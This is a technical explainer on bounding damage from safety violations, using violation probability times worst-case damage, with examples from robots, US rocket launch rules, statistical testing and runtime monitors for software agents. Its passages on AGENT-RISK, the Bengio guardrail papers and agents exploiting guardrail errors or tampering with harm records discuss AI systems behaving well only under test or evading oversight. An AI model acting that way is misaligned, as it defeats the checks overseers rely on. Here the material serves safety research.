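The ceiling implied by the penalty also depends on the task. If a customer wants the robot to go twice as fast and the designer raises v* from 2 to 4 without changing λ, the ceiling rises from 0.1 to 0.4, even though nobody has decided to accept four times as much damage. With an explicit threshold, the ceiling stays at 0.1, and the robot reaches the new target speed only when P is low enough.

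Unlike a threshold, the penalty keeps reducing damage below D as long as the reduction is worth more than the lost speed. If the designer knows how much performance a given reduction in damage is worth, a penalty with that weight is the better way to balance the two. A designer can also use both, minimizing the penalized objective subject to the threshold.

Neither method works if P is badly underestimated. Suppose the true collision probability is 0.1 but the network predicts 0.0001 because it has never seen this kind of obstacle. With the penalty, the robot travels at 1.998, and the true value of Pv² is about 0.4. Making λ ten times larger reduces the speed only to 1.98, which may be why a heavier penalty alone didn't make the simulated drone safer. An allowance for uncertainty raises P itself. Raising it from 5% to 27%, as in the earlier example, slows the robot in the table from about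 1.36 to 0.54.

### Whether equal products are equally acceptable

The product of violation probability and worst-case damage is the same at every point on the trade-off curve. For the delivery robot, a violation probability of 0.1 with a 20-euro damage cap exactly meets the 2-euro threshold, and so does a probability of 0.001 with a 2,000-euro cap. The two are equally acceptable under the inequality.

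Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to this way of measuring risk. They found the common definition "risk is probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates an unlikely disaster with a frequent small loss. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. On their definition, a risk is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. From this list an analyst can draw a *risk curve*, which gives the probability of at least x in damage for every amount x. Kaplan and Garrick argued that the risk is the whole curve, and that its average is too little information. (They added that one curve isn't enough either, since an analyst unsure of the probabilities needs a family of curves.)

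Expected damage is the area under the risk curve. The curve is never higher than p, the probability of a violation, and it is zero for x above d_max, the worst-case damage. It therefore fits inside a rectangle of height p and width d_max, whose area, p × d_max, is the bound on expected damage. The bound can stay the same when worst-case damage rises if the probability of a violation falls enough to offset it.

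For an operator with limited reserves, the same average loss can carry very different risks of running out of money. Suppose a small company has 1,000 euros in the bank and makes 100 independent trips, and each violation does the maximum damage. The company loses 200 euros on average whether p = 0.1 with a 20-euro cap or p = 0.001 with a 2,000-euro cap. In the first case, it would take at least 50 violations to use up the money, which is practically impossible. In the second, a single violation is enough, and the chance of at least one is 9.5%.

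For a company that makes a million trips and can absorb the losses, the difference nearly disappears. The robot with the 2,000-euro cap would have about 1,000 violations, and its total loss would usually be within a few per cent of 2 million euros. The product is therefore a reasonable way to compare money losses that someone can pool over many trips. Pooling doesn't help with deaths, because the trips that went well don't compensate a person who is killed.

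An operator can answer Kaplan and Garrick's objection in part by adding a separate ceiling C on severity:

p × d_max ≤ D  and  d_max ≤ C.

If C is 500 euros, the delivery robot may operate at that cap with p up to 0.004, but it may not operate at a cap of 2,000 euros, however low p is. A less strict alternative lowers the limit on p faster than severity rises. If the operator requires p × d_max² ≤ 40, the limit on p is still 0.1 at 20 euros, but it drops to 0.001 at 200 euros and 0.00001 at 2,000. Under either rule, the operator must make a judgement about large losses that can't be derived from the expected value.

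### The US rule for rocket launches

US rules for commercial rockets limit expected harm and add extra protection against rare disasters. Harm is counted in *casualties*, meaning people who die or are seriously injured. According to eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (text current as of 13 August 2026), an operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is at most 1 × 10⁻⁴, or one per 10,000 launches. The limit for workers at neighbouring launch sites is twice as high. The total includes casualties from falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects, but excludes people in aircraft, who have a separate limit.

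The operator must also protect against a "high consequence event" in areas that nobody involved in the launch controls. The operator can do this by installing a system that aborts the flight when something goes wrong, by demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable enough, or by showing that no reasonably foreseeable type of failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 1 × 10⁻³ *conditional expected casualties*.

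The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) explains how to calculate the conditional figure. The analyst divides the expected casualties from a failure by the probability of that failure, so the result doesn't depend on how often the vehicle fails. If we call the failure a violation, this is the mean severity, E[d | U], not the worst case. An average of 0.001 casualties could mean one chance in 100,000 of injuring 100 people. The FAA limits this averaging by asking operators to calculate the figure separately for each type of failure and, normally, for each second of flight. Otherwise, averaging in long stretches over empty ocean could hide a high figure for a few seconds over a city.

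Suppose all expected casualties come from failures in uncontrolled areas. If half of all flights fail, the general limit of 0.0001 allows a mean severity of 0.0002 casualties per failure. If one flight in ten fails, it allows 0.001, the same as the conditional limit. If one in 100 fails, the general limit alone would allow 0.01, but an operator who relies on the conditional limit must still stay at or below 0.001, so the extra reliability doesn't permit more severe accidents.

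SpARC, a rulemaking committee that recommended changes to the launch rules, objected to this feature. A vehicle returning from orbit often has to fly over populated land, and aborting the flight may not help, since breaking the vehicle up would scatter debris. The committee complained that such a vehicle fails the conditional limit even if an accident is extremely unlikely. The demonstrated reliability option helps little, because FAA guidance sets the standard at no failures in 87,000 flights, and the agency had licensed only 54 reentries at the time of the committee's report. Operators therefore routinely ask for waivers. The committee wanted to replace the numerical limit with a requirement that the risk of a high consequence event be "extremely remote".

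That would make the probability of failure count again. The change is attractive if good evidence shows that the probability is low, since a severity ceiling can forbid an activity whose expected harm is tiny. But 54 reentries can't establish a very low failure rate, so the claim would have to rest mainly on engineering analysis. A severity ceiling is most useful when nobody can check that analysis against a long flight record.

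The government is revising parts of the rule. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, describes three proposals announced in November 2026. One might let operators account for a vehicle breaking up during an uncontrolled return when they assess whether it could cause multiple casualties. Public comments are due by 9 December, and the government plans a larger overhaul of the licensing rules for 2027.

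### Who chooses the threshold

Held and colleagues let the operator choose D, which is enough if the operator pays for the damage. A delivery company that earns 5 euros per trip can decide to lose up to 2 euros per trip in broken parcels, and compare the gain from faster deliveries with the cost of more breakages. Kaplan and Garrick similarly argue that decisions about risk in general should weigh the risk along with the other costs and benefits of a choice.

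The company's profit is a poor basis for deciding how often its robot may injure pedestrians, because they are exposed to the danger without receiving any of the income. A public regulator sets the threshold for rocket launches. The regulations also limit the probability that any one member of the public becomes a casualty to one in a million per launch. Without that limit, a single person living near the launch site could bear the entire permitted risk of one in 10,000.

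SpARC traces the launch thresholds to values that federal launch sites adopted more than 15 years ago, rather than to a fresh calculation of costs and benefits. It argues that the FAA should review them regularly and consider raising them, given better analysis methods and the industry's economic importance. The committee also notes that the FAA has begun to count the risk to ships outside the launch and landing areas without changing the limits. Including more kinds of harm in d while D stays the same makes the rule stricter, so some launches that the FAA approved under its old rules may no longer qualify.

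The limit applies to each flight, so the total risk it allows grows with the number of flights. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* reports 217 American commercial launches in 2025 and an official forecast of 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. If every flight used its full allowance of 0.0001 expected casualties, the annual total would rise from about 0.02 to 1. The FAA presented SpARC with an alternative that would set an annual risk budget for the whole industry, based on the industry's value to the country compared with other forms of transport. Each mission would then get a limit that depended on what the vehicle could carry. Some members were interested, but the committee could not agree on it.

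## Estimating the violation probability

An operator can often read d_max off an enforced limit, but has to estimate p, usually by running the system and counting violations.

### What to count

The count is only as accurate as the test for a violation. For the PR2, a program can compare each reading of the hand's angle with the tilt limit. For the refund agent, the accounts show whether a refund exceeded what the customer paid. Reviewers have to judge whether the customer deserved the refund, and they will miss some violations. If they catch 80% of violations, the operator should divide the observed rate by 0.8. This correction can't account for a kind of violation that reviewers never catch.

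The definition of a violation must also cover every way the agent can cause damage. Suppose the only rule is that a refund may not exceed the purchase price, and the agent breaks it in 0.2% of tasks. The agent can still pay the wrong customer without breaking the rule, so a task without a violation can also cost up to the $200 spending limit. The bound is then 0.002 × 200 + 0.998 × 200 = $200 per task, the same as assuming the worst case every time. If the operator widens the rule to require the right customer, the right amount and a valid reason, p might rise to 2%, but no damage can occur without a violation, so the bound falls to 0.02 × 200 = $4 per task.

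The estimate also depends on whether violations are counted per time step or per episode. Ten bad steps out of 1,000 give p = 0.01 per time step. If the 1,000 steps make up five episodes, p per episode is 0.2 if all ten bad steps fall in one episode and 1 if every episode contains at least one.

### An upper limit from a count

If k of n independent trials contain a violation, the natural estimate of p is k/n. This estimate is unsuitable for the bound when n is small. A system with no violations in ten trials would get p = 0, and therefore no cap on its worst-case damage.

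A 95% upper confidence limit avoids this. It is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer violations in n trials is 5%, where k is the number observed. With no violations, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 1,000 trials, the limit is about 0.003. If the damage threshold D is 1, the operator can then set d_max at about 330.

| Violations in 1,000 trials | Estimate k/n | 95% upper limit | Highest cap for D = 1 |
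|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0030 | 334 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0047 | 211 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.0105 | 95 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.0289 | 35 |

To justify a cap of d_max this way, the operator needs about 3 × d_max / D trials without a violation, so a lower cap reduces the testing required as well as the worst-case damage. With D = 1, a cap of 330 requires about 1,000 trials, and a cap of one million requires about three million.

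Higher confidence also takes more trials. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 4,602 trials without a failure, which support 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. This assumes that the test detects every failure and that each kind of input comes up as often as in real use.

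The limit is also invalid if the operator keeps testing new versions until one passes. A system with p = 0.003 gets through 1,000 trials without a violation about 5% of the time. If the operator tests 20 equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Why 95% confidence is not enough

A confidence limit only describes how often the procedure goes wrong, so the limit of 0.003 can't be treated as if it were p. To say how likely p is to be below 0.003, the operator needs a *prior*, which is a probability distribution for p before the test. Updating the prior with the test results gives the *posterior*. The expected damage given everything the operator knows is then at most E[p] × d_max, where E[p] is the posterior mean of p.

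Suppose the operator knows only that p is below 0.003 with 95% probability. The other 5% could all be at p = 1, so the mean could be as high as

0.95 × 0.003 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.053.

With D = 1, the cap falls from about 330 to 19.

Bishop and colleagues came to this problem through software for nuclear power stations. Engineers sometimes argue that if they are 99% confident that a failure probability is below 0.00001, they can treat it as certain to be below 0.001. Bishop and colleagues give such arguments a formal basis, but warn that the result can be "very unforgiving" without extensive evidence of failure-free operation. In this example, the mean failure probability could be as high as 0.01, ten times the engineers' figure. Lowering this bound to 0.001 would require more than 99.9% confidence.

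A uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test, gives a much lower answer. After n trials without a violation, the posterior mean is 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.001 for 1,000 trials and allows a cap of about 1,000. This posterior also puts about 5% probability on values of p above 0.003, but the average p within that 5% is only about 0.004. A system with p = 1 would have failed the first trial. It is therefore appropriate to use 0.053 if the operator knows only the 95% statement or suspects that the trials were worthless.

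A uniform prior can look pessimistic for well-made software, since it implies an average p of 0.5 before testing. However, assuming with certainty that the trials are independent and representative is optimistic.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, then finds the worst result among all the priors consistent with it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the violation probability p is at most 0.001, and states nothing else about it. The mean of p could be as high as 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101. After 1,000 independent trials without a violation, the mean can be at most about 0.00104. The worst prior now puts the remaining 10% near p = 0.002, because a much larger p would almost certainly have produced a violation.

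*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that these worst-case results approach the ordinary Bayesian ones as the assessor specifies more of the prior. The worst prior also depends on the quantity being calculated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which studies autonomous vehicles, warns that if an assessor finds the prior that gives the worst mean and reuses it to calculate confidence in a limit, the result will look conservative but be too optimistic.

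### When trials are not independent

Time steps in the same episode are rarely independent trials. Held and colleagues adjust their policy after batches of five episodes, each with 200 steps. If the grip at the start determines whether the whole episode is safe, a batch contains only five independent results. Five episodes without a violation give a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45 on the violation probability and a cap of about 2, whereas treating all 1,000 steps as independent would give a cap of about 330.

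Real episodes usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n trials without a failure is then

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ = p, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ = 1, it reduces to 1 − p, so a thousand trials provide no more information than one. For any λ in between, setting the formula equal to 5% with n = 1,000 gives an upper limit on p. If runs of violations average ten steps (λ = 0.9), the limit is about 0.029, or about ten times the limit for independent trials. If they average 200 steps, it is about 0.34.

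The operator usually doesn't know λ, and even a small doubt about independence can matter. Suppose an operator has a uniform prior on p and thinks there is a 1% chance that λ = 1 and a 99% chance that the trials are independent. The probability of a thousand trials without a violation is 1/2 if λ = 1, but only 1/1,001 if the trials are independent. Observing no violations therefore raises the probability that λ = 1 from 1% to 83%, and the mean of p becomes about 0.28 instead of the 0.001 it would be under independence. The uniform prior exaggerates this effect because it makes a long run without violations very unlikely under independence. Salako and Zhao let the assessor state a probability of correlation and then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with it. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

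The simplest precaution is to count the episodes that contain a violation. The share of steps with a violation can't exceed the share of episodes with one, so a limit on the episode rate also limits the step rate, however the violations cluster within an episode. The episodes still have to be independent, which is doubtful if they all begin with the arm in the same position. In some of the simulated trials from 2017, the measured damage exceeded the threshold, which Held and colleagues attribute to random variation in small batches. This didn't happen with larger batches.

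### When past counts stop applying

Even a large, independent sample gives an estimate of p only for the system that the operator tested. A learning robot changes its policy after every batch, so Held and colleagues add an allowance for how much p might rise after the next update.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested how well old records predict the harm from a changed software agent. Their agent ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a second model scored the risk of each command. The proposed change was a gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try something else. The old system let every command through, so its records can't show what the agent does after a refusal. A log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether either of two such gates was acceptable.

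Suppose the log has 1,000 episodes, and the new gate would have refused nothing in 900 of them. Two of these 900 were harmful. In the other 100, the gate would have refused a command, and we can't tell from the log what would have happened next. The harm rate with the new gate could therefore be anywhere from 0.2% to 10.2%, before allowing for sampling error. Zhao and colleagues narrowed the range by restoring the sandbox to its state just before each refusal and running the agent from there. This led to the same decision as a live test for both gates, with half as many calls to the agent.

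Differences between the test and live conditions also produced errors. Tests that started from a clean state mispredicted live runs in a shared workspace, and tests of an agent that didn't know about the gate mispredicted live runs in which the agent had been told about it. The second error is evidence that what an agent knows about its oversight can change its behaviour, but not that the agent was hiding anything. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, raises the more worrying possibility that an AI system recognizes a test and behaves well only during it. He gives no measurements, though Zhao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Needham and others on models telling tests from deployment.

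Bengio also argues that attackers may be creative in ways the tests did not cover. A fraudster looks for requests that honest customers never send and tries again after each failure. The operator therefore has to test against attackers separately, and a new attack method can make those results outdated too.

### Estimating risk before each action

A single p averages over easy and difficult situations. If the system can estimate the risk of each action beforehand, the operator can block the dangerous ones or apply a lower cap only when needed.

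*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) estimates the violation probability for an agent that is still learning how its surroundings work. The agent counts where each action has led and uses the counts to estimate the chance of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps, along with the uncertainty in that estimate. If the mean risk is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with those values, puts the risk below about 0.064 with at least 95% probability. The bound is approximate because the mean and standard deviation are approximate. The calculation also assumes that the agent will afterwards choose the safest actions it knows, so the estimate may be too low if the agent goes back to pursuing reward.

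In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a harder case, in which several theories of the world fit the data and disagree about the danger. One of the theories is right, but the majority could disagree with it. The highest estimate of the danger can't be lower than the right theory's estimate, but following it would forbid almost everything if some of the theories are absurd. The method is therefore to find the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

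If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, the method selects the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, the probability of harm that this theory predicts is at least the true probability, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

For other data, the method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

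Here is an invented example with three theories, each with a prior probability of one third.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is about 0.017. With α = 0.05, the method drops theory C and gives a bound of 0.05. But for the guarantee to hold with δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The method then keeps theory C, which has a posterior probability of only 2%, and the bound rises to 0.6.

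The damage bound must also include δ. If the method gives a limit of q on the probability of harm, and that limit can fail with probability δ, expected damage is at most (q + δ) × d_max. With δ = 0.05, the bound can't fall below 0.05 × d_max, however safe the action looks. A smaller δ requires a smaller α, which keeps more pessimistic theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten slot machines, where an unusually high reward causes an explosion and ends the episode. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the agent started with 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the rewards. The guardrail rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, which kept explosions rare but left the agent with little reward. In this game, δ = 0.05 would require α below about 0.00005. Even a guardrail that knew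 the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% risk. A 10% risk at every step gives a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps.

The game is small enough for exact calculation, but a realistic set of theories is too large. The paper leaves open how to compute the posterior and how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly enough to check each action. It suggests training neural networks to approximate both, but the networks' errors could make the bound too low, and an agent might learn to exploit those errors. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be in the set with a prior probability above zero.

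Another difficulty is that a theory predicting harm and a theory predicting recorded harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails. If α is small enough, the method is likely to keep both theories until then, so it could block a first attempt to tamper with the recording, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### A runtime monitor for software agents

Practical monitors use much simpler models. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. The monitor learns from recorded runs how often one combination of facts follows another. It then calculates the probability that the current run will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes by stopping the run or adding a warning to the agent's instructions.

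The simulated household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, and the monitor learned each task from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent reduces p by a factor of about 16, so the operator could raise the damage cap by the same factor, but the agent finishes only one task in ten. Warnings preserve most of the agent's usefulness, but 14% of runs were still unsafe even though the monitor issues a warning whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%. Because the threshold does not limit p, the operator has to measure p again with the monitor running.

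Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving car. With a required probability of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on the safe test runs and warned of a violation up to 15.84 seconds ahead. In another scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead, too late to brake. The monitor gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, with a required probability of 0.7, but at that setting it also raised an alarm on every safe run.

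The 30 recorded runs per scenario are too few for a statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that being 95% confident that the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. The guarantee would also depend on the chosen facts capturing everything about the past that affects what happens next. Even with the guarantee, the true violation probability could be 0.11 when the predicted one is 0.01. For D = 1, this would lower the permitted cap from 100 to about 9.

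## Limiting the worst damage a violation can cause

A controller can cap the torque it commands from a motor in a robot arm. This limits the command, but the damage bound needs a limit on the resulting damage. The command moves the arm, the arm presses on something, the pressure breaks or hurts it, and the breakage may lead to further losses. A severity cap like this gives a true d_max only if each of these steps has a known worst case.

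| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Command | Every route to the motors passes through the limit, and nothing raises the limit during operation |
| Motion | The arm can't move faster or push harder than planned, even if a sensor fails or the power goes off |
| Contact | The peak force or energy has a known ceiling, including the first instant of impact |
| Effect | The operator knows the most harm this force can do to the weakest object or person within reach |
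| Consequences | The damage figure includes losses that appear later |

If any row is false, the operator's d_max is only an estimate, and a single violation can exceed it.

### Torque, force and speed limits

*Torque clipping* replaces any commanded torque above the limit with the limit. If the policy outputs 25 newton-metres and the limit is 10, the joint applies 10. Clipping needs no model of the surroundings, but the force it allows depends on how far from the joint contact happens. A torque of 10 newton-metres pushes with 20 newtons (N) at a point half a metre from the joint, and with 100 N on a finger caught 10 centimetres from it.

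Those forces apply to a slow push, but an arm that swings freely also gathers speed. A torque of 10 newton-metres acting through a quarter turn gives it about 16 joules of energy. If the arm behaves like a 5-kilogram mass at its tip, the tip is then moving at 2.5 metres per second and will hit with a force much greater than 20 N.

A *force limit* applies to the force at the robot's hand. Some controllers limit the force they command without checking the force the hand exerts. Others measure the contact force and back off when it rises, but they can react only after contact begins. A *speed limit* restricts the arm's energy before contact. It protects against impacts, but a slow arm can still crush a person's trapped hand, so a robot that works near people usually needs both limits. Zhang and colleagues would also limit how fast the force rises and its *impulse*, which is force multiplied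 by time.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

Suppose a robot with effective mass m_R (how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact) hits a body part with effective mass m_H. They approach each other at relative speed v, and the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k. The energy available to compress the spring is ½μv², where

μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

is the *reduced mass*. The rest of the kinetic energy belongs to the shared motion of the two bodies and compresses nothing.

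When the spring is shortest, by a distance x, it stores ½kx² and pushes back with a force F = kx. The stored energy is therefore F²/(2k). Setting this equal to ½μv² gives the peak force:

F = v√(μk).

A force limit F_max then becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ F_max / √(μk).

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people, uses this model. According to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), the specification assumes a fully inelastic contact, in which all the available energy goes into the body part.

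For the back of the hand, the specification allows 280 N in the first half second and sets the stiffness at 75,000 newtons per metre. If a robot has an effective mass of 15 kilograms and the hand weighs 0.6 kilograms and is free to recoil, the reduced mass is about 0.58 kilograms, so the speed limit is 280 / √(0.58 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per second. A hand resting on a table can't recoil, so it acts like part of a very heavy body. The reduced mass then rises to 15 kilograms, and the speed limit falls to 0.26 metres per second. A robot that used the first limit when the second applied would hit the hand with about 1,430 N, five times the permitted force.

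*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports permitted speeds for two commercial robot arms, 0.26 metres per second for the UR10e and 0.32 for the KUKA iiwa. These speeds imply reduced masses of about 15 and 10 kilograms. A reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two colliding masses, and a hand weighs far less than 10 kilograms, so the calculation must treat the hand as unable to recoil.

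The formula uses the relative speed of the robot and the person, so a person who reaches towards the robot at 1 metre per second adds that to the robot's own speed. Under the specification, an engineer can take the robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. If the 15-kilogram robot picks up 5 kilograms and nobody updates the setting, the peak force on a trapped hand will be 15% higher than calculated.

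In the same model, a torque limit alone may not keep impact forces low. At 2.5 metres per second, the arm that could push with only 20 N at its tip would hit a fixed object of the same stiffness with a force of about 1,500 N. Peak force is proportional to speed and energy to speed squared, so the right damage law for a speed cap depends on whether force or energy causes the harm.

### What the robot standards limit

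*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces how the 2016 specification became part of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition of that standard had not covered collaborative robotics, so the specification filled the gap with limits on force, pressure and speed. Part 2 of the new edition (ISO, 2025) includes most of the specification's requirements. The contact limits are in an informative annex, which offers guidance, while the main text includes a clause on checking them.

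The 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, including the workpiece and the program, can qualify as collaborative. This fits the damage bound, because d_max depends on the whole application and not on the arm alone. The same arm might carry a box of paper tissues or a small hot metal bolt, to use two of ISO's examples.

The specification distinguishes *transient* contact, in which the body part can move away, from *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot clamps it against something. For the back of the hand, the permitted force drops from 280 N to 140 N after half a second, so a robot can meet the limit at impact and then exceed the lower one by continuing to push.

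The force and pressure limits for robot contact with people are based on pain thresholds. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* describes a University of Mainz study that used 100 volunteers to find the force or pressure at which pain begins in 29 regions of the body. Pain usually starts well before injury, so the limits leave some margin. But 100 volunteers are unlikely to include the most sensitive person a robot will ever touch. ISO restricts the standard to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, so the limits don't apply to a robot in a home with children.

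Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the contact formula by driving a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa downwards onto a force-measuring device. The formula substantially underestimated some impacts, which can make an application dangerous, and overestimated others, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. Svarny and colleagues recommend taking a limited number of measurements and fitting a model that predicts force from the arm's speed, its height and its distance from the base. Such a model can be more accurate, but its predictions can still be wrong, so an operator who wants an upper limit on force should add a margin for the model's largest errors.

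Clamping, where a robot traps a body part against a surrounding structure, is a further difficulty. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022) extends the specification's model to estimate the force in these cases.

The measuring device can also distort the result. DGUV (2022), the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, asks testers to convert the measured force if the device's spring is stiffer or softer than the body part. In the contact model, a device with a quarter of the correct stiffness records half the correct force at the same speed and reduced mass.

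### Gears that broke under a force ceiling

*FORGE-plus* (Rah and Oh, 2026) simulated a robot arm that stayed within its commanded force limit and still broke half the parts. The task was to fit a plastic gear onto a shaft with 0.4 millimetres of clearance. Each gear had its own breaking force, drawn from 38 ± 5 N and hidden from the robot, and counted as broken if the peak contact force exceeded it. A neural network chose the movements, and a clamp in the control loop capped the commanded force at a limit set before each episode.

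In one condition, a language model chose a ceiling of about 10 N from a written description of the part. In another, the simulation looked up each gear's breaking force, which no real operator would know, and set the ceiling 5 N below it, at about 33 N on average. A third condition used 60 N for every gear.

| Commanded ceiling | Episodes | Gears broken | Mean peak force | 95th percentile | Highest peak |
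|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 200 | 0% | 14.9 N | 16.8 N | 20.2 N |
| About 33 N | 201 | 49.8% | 33.9 N | 44.9 N | 53.8 N |
| 60 N | 205 | 100% | 34.6 N | 42.2 N | 47.1 N |

If the clamp had limited the contact force, no gear in the second row could have broken. The average peak was close to the average ceiling, but the worst peaks reached 45 to 54 N. An operator who relied on the ceiling would have estimated the worst-case damage as zero.

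The contact model suggests one reason. It assumes that the motor stops pushing at the moment of contact. If the motor instead keeps pushing with a constant force F₀ against a fixed object, its work adds to the energy of the impact, and the peak becomes

F = F₀ + √(F₀² + v²μk).

Even if the arm starts at rest and touching the object (v = 0), the peak force is 2F₀, because the arm gains speed while it compresses the contact. This is only a rough guide, since damping reduces the overshoot and a real controller adjusts its push. Still, limiting the command does not by itself limit the contact force, and the highest peak with the 10 N ceiling in place was about 20 N.

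The 10 N setting worked because it left room for the overshoot. With no breakages in 200 episodes, the 95% upper limit on the breakage rate is about 1.5%, if the episodes are independent. That figure covers only undisturbed insertions. In a second test, the gear slipped 5 millimetres in the gripper in every episode, and the robot could retry with the ceiling kept at 10 N. Using the recovery method that Rah and Oh propose, it broke 3 of 25 gears with each of two grippers. One force peak reached 48.3 N, nearly five times the ceiling. The overshoot measured in normal operation can therefore be far smaller than the overshoot in the unusual situations where violations are most likely. When the ceiling was raised by 25% after every failed attempt, the robot broke 24 of 25 gears with one gripper. With the other, it broke none but never seated a gear.

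Rah and Oh also found dangerous ways the system could bypass the force-limited controller. A separate, stiffer controller moved the arm between stages. After a timeout, the system switched to it while a gear was still wedged, and the arm crushed the gear with 213 N. During another recovery movement, the contact force reached 319 N because the program measured the descent by the position of the arm instead of the height of the gear. The system also capped the commanded force globally at 120 N.

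The results for the 60 N ceiling are hard to reconcile with the rest. If all 205 gears broke, their average breaking force must have been below the mean peak of 34.6 N, yet it should have been close to 38 N. Rah and Oh don't explain the gap. Episodes with weak gears may have ended sooner, so a count of the first 200 or so to finish would have included too many of them. The same bias could have inflated the 49.8% figure. These are also rigid-body simulations in which whether a part breaks depends on a single number, and Rah and Oh make no claim about real robots.

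### A limit that tightens on contact

A low force ceiling slows a robot down even when it is touching nothing. In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) use a ceiling that is high in free space and drops when a sensor detects contact. They tested it on a real UR3e arm learning to insert industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of clearance.

The ceiling at each moment is α(F) × F_max, where F is the measured contact force and

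α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min)e^(−F/θ).

The constant α_min sets how low the ceiling can go, and θ sets how quickly it falls. With F_max = 30 N and illustrative values of α_min = 0.12 and θ = 1.7 N, the ceiling is 30 N in free space, 11.7 N at a measured force of 2 N, and 5 N at a measured force of 5 N. If the robot tries to push harder than that, the force settles at 5 N, where the ceiling equals the measured force.

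The ceiling must not react too strongly to a reading. With these values, a reading 1 N too high lowers the ceiling by about 0.8 N, so the next reading is about 0.8 N too low. The one after that is about 0.64 N too high, and the error keeps shrinking toward zero. If the same first reading lowered the ceiling by 1.5 N, each swing would be larger than the last.

In 20 collision trials, the robot tried to push with 20 N against a rigid stop. The measured force settled to within 1 N of the 5 N target after 0.303 seconds on average, and then varied with a standard deviation of 0.37 N. Stranghöner and colleagues also compared the adaptive limit with a fixed one while a person steered the arm to collect demonstrations. The adaptive limit gave a 100% success rate and an average time of 4.5 seconds, compared with 90% and 5.2 seconds for the fixed limit, where all the failures were timeouts.

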